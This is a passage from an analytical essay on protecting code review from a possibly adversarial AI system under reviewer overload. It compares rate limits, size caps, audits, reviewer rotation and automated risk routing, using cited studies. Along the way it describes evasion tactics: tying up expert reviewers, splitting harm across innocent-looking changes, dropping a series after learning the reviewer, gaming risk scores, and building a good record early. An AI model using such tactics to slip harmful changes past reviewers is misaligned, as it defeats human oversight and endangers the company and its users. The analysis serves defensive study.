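However, a careful rule may be predictable. The combined rule divides an expert's score by about 1.65 for each review she has open, so two open reviews reduce her score to 37% of normal. A proposer then has a reason to occupy the expert with harmless changes, so that a harmful one goes to someone less qualified. Drawing reviewers at random from the three or four best candidates would make this tactic less reliable, and limiting open changes would make it harder.

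Mozilla often sends changes to Firefox to a group that looks after the relevant part of the program, and any member can review them. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) compared these requests with requests to named people, using about 66,000 sets of changes. Changes sent to groups were less likely to break something that had worked before, and reviewers accepted them about as quickly. This doesn't prove that group requests caused the improvement, because the two kinds of request may have involved different work in ways the statistical model missed. But it suggests that a proposer needn't choose a particular expert to get a good review.

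But if group members pick their own work, careless reviewers can end up with more of it because they finish faster. If the 40% reviewer took half of the van company's changes and the others split the rest evenly, a harmful change would pass 39% of the time. Choosing reviewers at random from the people who know that part of the program would be safer.

### What rotation leaves unsolved

Rotating reviewers doesn't increase the number of changes they can review. If the AI system sends 200 changes a day to five reviewers who can each examine 25 carefully, they still average 40 each, however the company assigns the changes. Giving reviewers breaks makes the shortage worse unless someone else covers for them.

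Changing reviewers also does little if they all miss the same things. Suppose none of the five understands how the program checks permissions, so each misses 90% of changes that weaken those checks. Rotation would then leave the chance of catching such a change at 10%. Shared training could cause this, and so could an AI-written summary that all five rely on. Where a change needs two reviewers, the company could choose them from different teams. In Jecmen and colleagues' tests, the algorithm could avoid assigning reviewers from the same group of 15 to the same paper without any further loss in match quality.

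Random assignment can also scatter the pieces of a harmful change among reviewers. If the AI system splits a change into two pieces that each look innocent, the same reviewer gets both only one time in five. With three pieces, the chance that one person sees them all is 1 in 25. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all of it to the reviewer. The company could assign a whole series to one randomly chosen reviewer. But the system would learn the reviewer's identity after the first piece and could abandon the series unless it had drawn the 40% reviewer. To prevent this, the company would have to treat any later attempt at the same work as part of the original series.

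### A lasting owner and a random second reviewer

The company can combine familiarity with unpredictability by requiring two approvals for each change. The first comes from the long-term owner of that part of the program, who knows the code and sees every change to it, including every change in a series. The second comes from a reviewer picked at random for each change, who brings a fresh view and prevents the proposer from relying on the owner's habits or trust.

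Suppose the owner is the engineer who catches 80% of harmful changes. The other four miss 27.5% on average. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, a harmful change gets past both 0.20 × 0.275 = 5.5% of the time, compared with 26% for one random reviewer.

The two reviewers' mistakes probably won't be independent, and each may try less hard, expecting the other to catch any problem. Kucera and colleagues cite research on social loafing of this kind among people who share a queue of tasks. If loafing doubled both reviewers' miss rates, a harmful change would pass 22% of the time, and two reviews would be barely better than one by a randomly assigned reviewer. To discourage loafing, the company could have each reviewer record a decision before seeing the other's.

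A second approval also halves throughput. Five reviewers who can each do 25 reviews a day can handle 125 changes if each change needs one review, but only 62 if each needs two. If the company sent only a random fifth of changes to a second reviewer, it could handle about 104 a day, but a harmful change would pass about 17% of the time even if the reviewers were fully independent.

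## The four defenses compared on one budget of reviewer time

A second approval, a deep audit and ten more minutes on a difficult change all take up the same engineers' working hours. The van company can therefore compare its defenses by how each uses eight hours of reviewing time.

### What eight hours buy

Suppose an ordinary review takes 15 minutes and a deep audit takes two hours. Eight hours is enough for 32 reviews, or for 24 reviews and one audit. On the fatigue curve assumed for the company's engineer, a harmful change that comes last, after 31 other reviews, passes 34% of the time. If she does only 24 reviews and an auditor checks one of those changes at random, it passes about 19% of the time.

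Nearly all of this gain comes from the lighter load. Stopping at 24 reviews cuts the harmful change's chance of getting through from 34% to 20%, because the engineer is still fresh when she reaches the last change. The audit has only a one-in-24 chance of selecting the harmful change. Even if it detects 95% of the harmful changes it examines, it lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point.

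The engineer might do better to spend those two hours on her 24 reviews, giving each 20 minutes instead of 15. If each change takes 10 minutes of fixed work plus one minute of reading per 10 lines, as assumed earlier, a 15-minute review covers 50 lines, so the extra five minutes would halve her reading speed. By Paulk's estimate, that would be associated with a rise of three to seven percentage points in the share of defects found. The gain might be smaller for hidden harm, but it is several times what the audit adds.

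Two engineers could also share the work. If each did 16 reviews, neither would tire, and a harmful change reviewed last would pass 20% of the time, with no loss of throughput. However, the second engineer may not know the code and so may take longer. If each review took that person 50% longer, 16 reviews would take six hours instead of four, and the extra two hours would be as much time as an audit takes.

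If the company shuffles the 32 changes, one engineer misses a harmful change about 22% of the time, and shuffling takes almost no extra time. But if the queue grew to 100 changes, she would still have to hurry to finish in eight hours or leave most of them for another day.

A size cap also uses reviewer time. Under the same assumptions, splitting one 400-line change into eight adds 70 minutes, more than half the time an audit takes.

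### When an audit is worth eight reviews

Audits are more useful when a proposer needs several harmful changes to get through. With one audit a day among 24 changes, the company has about a 4% chance of catching any particular harmful change that has passed review. If the proposer spreads ten harmful pieces over ten days, and an auditor would recognize any one of them, the chance of catching at least one is about 33%. For 20 pieces over 20 days, it is about 55%.

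Deterrence requires more auditing. A 4% chance of being caught deters a proposer only if it stands to lose about 24 times what it could gain. If the penalty is nine times the gain, as in the earlier example, the company has to audit about 10.5% of changes. Eight hours a day then cover about 17 reviews and 1.8 audits, nearly half the throughput of reviews alone.

An audit is also worthwhile for harm that ordinary reviewers rarely recognize. Suppose the company has two hours to spend on a pile of unexamined changes, enough for eight fresh reviews or one audit. If each review caught 80% of harm, the eight reviews would catch almost seven times as many harmful changes as the audit. But if ordinary reviews caught less than about 12% of a particular kind of harm, the audit would catch more of it. The company could plant test changes to find out which kinds of harm fall below that level.

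### How the defenses cover for one another

Each defense gives the proposer a reason to change its behavior in a way that another defense can limit.

| Defense | What it bounds | Main cost | Proposer's likeliest response | Defense that closes that route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Number of changes per day | Eight fewer changes for every two hours saved | Make each change larger | Size cap |
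| Size cap | Amount of code in one change | Repeated fixed work, such as 70 minutes when a 400-line change becomes eight | Spread harm over pieces that look innocent | Deep audits that include linked changes |
| Deep audits | How many harmful changes are likely to escape a close look | Two hours each, or eight reviews | Add harmless changes so that the audits cover a smaller share | Rate limit |
| Reviewer rotation | How much a proposer gains from one reviewer's weaknesses | Extra time for people who don't know the code | Favor harm that all the reviewers tend to miss | Deep audits that use different checks |

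A team can reasonably adopt the rate limit and size cap first, because together they limit how much code is submitted each day and keep a fixed number of audits from covering an ever smaller share of it. Rotation can come later, since it doesn't reduce an overloaded team's workload.

Some pairs of defenses take more reviewer time together than the two would separately. A strict size cap makes audits longer, because an auditor who has to trace eight linked changes will probably need more than two hours. Rotation also adds to the time a size cap takes, because several unfamiliar reviewers may each have to learn the background to the same work unless one person reviews the whole series.

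### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, a software company set a goal of doubling its merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. He et al. studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit its developers' use of commercial AI coding tools, which made it an unusually favorable place to try this.

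The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase. He et al. associate AI use with a rise of about 46% in their main estimate, which compares developers with coworkers in the same months. The researchers are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

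The company's human reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load on each person doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only silent approvals stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before.

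After adjusting for size, pull requests labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection. Reviewers seem to have put real effort into some changes while giving many others little or no attention.

The usual measures of quality barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

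None of these measures can show whether rare harmful changes got through. The merge rate counts approvals, so a harmful change that fools a reviewer raises it. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and no one might notice that the van company's overnight record was missing until someone needed it. Rare harm also hardly affects the totals. If 20 of 20,000 merged changes were harmful and developers later reverted all 20, the share of reverts would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

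He and colleagues therefore conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Planting test changes before and after the increase in volume would have given a more direct answer, at least for the kinds of harm planted.

### Other responses to overload

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of AI-written pull requests became more common in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for human-written ones.

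In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work appears to get more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues warn that equally reasonable choices can reverse such trends.

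Some open-source projects have stopped accepting outside code. Flue, a framework for building AI agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). This amounts to a rate limit of zero on outsiders' code, although they can still report bugs and suggest features.

The software company Vercel used its own agents on the backlog of its AI SDK project, which had reached more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June 2026. One agent reproduces a bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it. Four weeks later, Vercel claimed that this system was writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged. An engineer on the project said in a video that contributions from agents with a known record take less time to review than those from the community.

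MacManus describes how systems of this kind reduce the work of sorting reports and reproducing bugs, but a person typically still has to spend attention deciding whether to merge. Trust in a familiar agent can make that decision faster, but it can also make the reviewer less likely to notice when the agent's behavior changes.

### Automated review of low-risk changes at Meta

Meta tries to reduce the number of changes that need a human reviewer instead of slowing down the proposers. In a year, the amount of code in each change by a human developer roughly doubled, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

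RADAR, Meta's automated review system, lets many AI-written changes merge without human review if they pass three checks:

1. **Fixed rules** exclude sensitive categories, such as code subject to financial-reporting law, and sources that Meta hasn't approved.
2. **A risk score** estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. In some parts of the company, trusted sources qualify if a change is among the safest 50%, and others only if it is among the safest 20%.
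3. **An AI reviewer** reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and have a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any check goes to a person. For employees' own changes, the default risk cutoff is much stricter, at the safest 5%. Some changes made by fixed programs skip the individual AI review because Meta has already approved the program that makes them.

RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed at one-third the rate of other changes, and the incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. Since RADAR accepts only changes that seem safe, comparing them with equally low-risk changes reviewed by people would better show what automation gained or lost.

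Meta later relaxed a risk cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the approval rate reached about 60%. Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety, but they give one overall incident rate instead of separate rates for before and after. They also report that the median time spent in review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. Their other speed figure, a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close, can't be literally correct because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

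For the van company, risk-based routing seems to reduce throughput much less than a rate limit would. Suppose its AI system sends 100 changes a day, of which automated review handles 76 and the engineer handles 24. Throughput could stay near 100, and she would still be fresh for every change she saw. Turan's simulation supports this, since its tired reviewer did better when a filter sent fewer actions.

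As with risk-weighted audits, the weak point is that a proposer can learn what the system scores as low-risk. If it makes a harmful change look safe, the engineer never sees the change, and only the automated reviewer or any later audit could still catch it. A risk score meant to predict accidents may also be poor at recognizing deliberate harm, such as a small deletion that causes no visible failure.

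Meta also restricts its AI agents by having them work from runbooks, which are preset instructions for one kind of edit. Each runbook needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reverts and few human rejections. Runbooks also have daily limits, which range from 10 changes to 2,000, so Meta's alternative to throttling still includes rate limits. But a runbook with a good record can get a looser risk cutoff and a higher daily limit, which would give a patient proposer a reason to behave well at first.

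The van company could also have a person check a random sample of what the automated reviewer approved. In two hours, that person could give eight of the 76 changes an ordinary review, or give one a deep audit.

### Which strategies developers find helpful

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among respondents to the relevant question, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 56% felt more mentally drained by reviewing than before.

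Respondents chose the two most helpful strategies from those they had used or seen. The most popular, at 27%, was having authors check their own work before submitting it. Giving reviewers more information about the author's intent came next at 26%, followed by better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code at 19%. Assigning more people or hours to review got 11%.

The rule against oversized pull requests also got 11%. It was the only one of the four defenses on the list, so the survey has no ranking for rate limits, random audits or rotation. Its low position may be misleading, because fewer than half as many people had encountered it as had encountered self-review. Roughly three in five of the people who had encountered the size rule put it in their top two, compared with two in three for self-review.

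Self-review takes none of the reviewer's time. It can remove careless mistakes and leave the reviewer free to think about what the change is for. But a proposer that wants a harmful change approved won't report the harm in its own work, and its explanation of its intent may be false. The strategies that developers liked most are therefore better suited to overload from honest proposers than to an attack.

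Of the respondents who answered, 78% thought AI review tools had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought the tools had made reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, and slightly more on one measure. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. More than half of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

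These are opinions about what helps, not measurements of catch rates. Reviewers can describe their own workload well, but they can't report the harmful changes they missed.

### The dispute over throttling to human speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes similar pressure at the company, which develops the AI model Claude. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

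Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it once AI-written code is as good as theirs. It says human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if they can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that review had already become the constraint inside the company. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website.

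People who see review mainly as a bottleneck argue that limiting AI systems to human speed wastes too much of their capacity. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) objects that having a person read every line "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity". He prefers stronger checks for risky changes and lighter ones for safe changes, but asks what independent evidence remains if one AI model writes a change and another approves it. Others want to remove people from review entirely. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human code review.

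Competition makes a limit harder to maintain. If the van company accepts 24 changes a day while a rival accepts 100, its managers will have a reason to raise the limit every time the rival offers something first. Pressure can also come from within, as it did at the company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. A limit shared by all competitors would be easier to keep, but each company would have to trust the others to observe it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, but that proposal concerns the pace of AI development as a whole, not the review of individual changes.

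A rate limit may sacrifice less than the number of delayed changes suggests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, cited by Bhati, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that autonomous agents increased saved edits to code by 180% but software releases by only 30%. If most of the extra code never reaches users, a rate limit might hold back a lot of work that nobody would miss. But slow review may be one reason releases lag, in which case a limit would keep useful work from users. To find out, a company could add reviewers to some teams and see whether those teams release more.

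Defenders of human review want people to remain responsible for what AI systems change. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP and the Debian software project require human review of all pull requests. But these rules don't provide the hours needed to follow them. An engineer who has done 55 reviews catches only a fifth of harmful changes on the assumed curve. If she has to approve another 45, the changes are delayed and the company gets very little protection. It also gets a record of human approvals that may make the changes look safer than they are.

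A company can openly let some changes skip human review. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes those are, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and tracking the code that people no longer examine. The company can then base the rate limit on the changes that need human review.

How much this reduces throughput depends on how many changes need human review. If only 24 of the van company's 100 daily changes need it, one engineer can review them all without becoming a bottleneck. If 60 do, the company has to find two more engineers or accept fewer changes. If managers respond by relabeling 36 of those changes as low-risk, the company will keep its throughput by giving up the protection.
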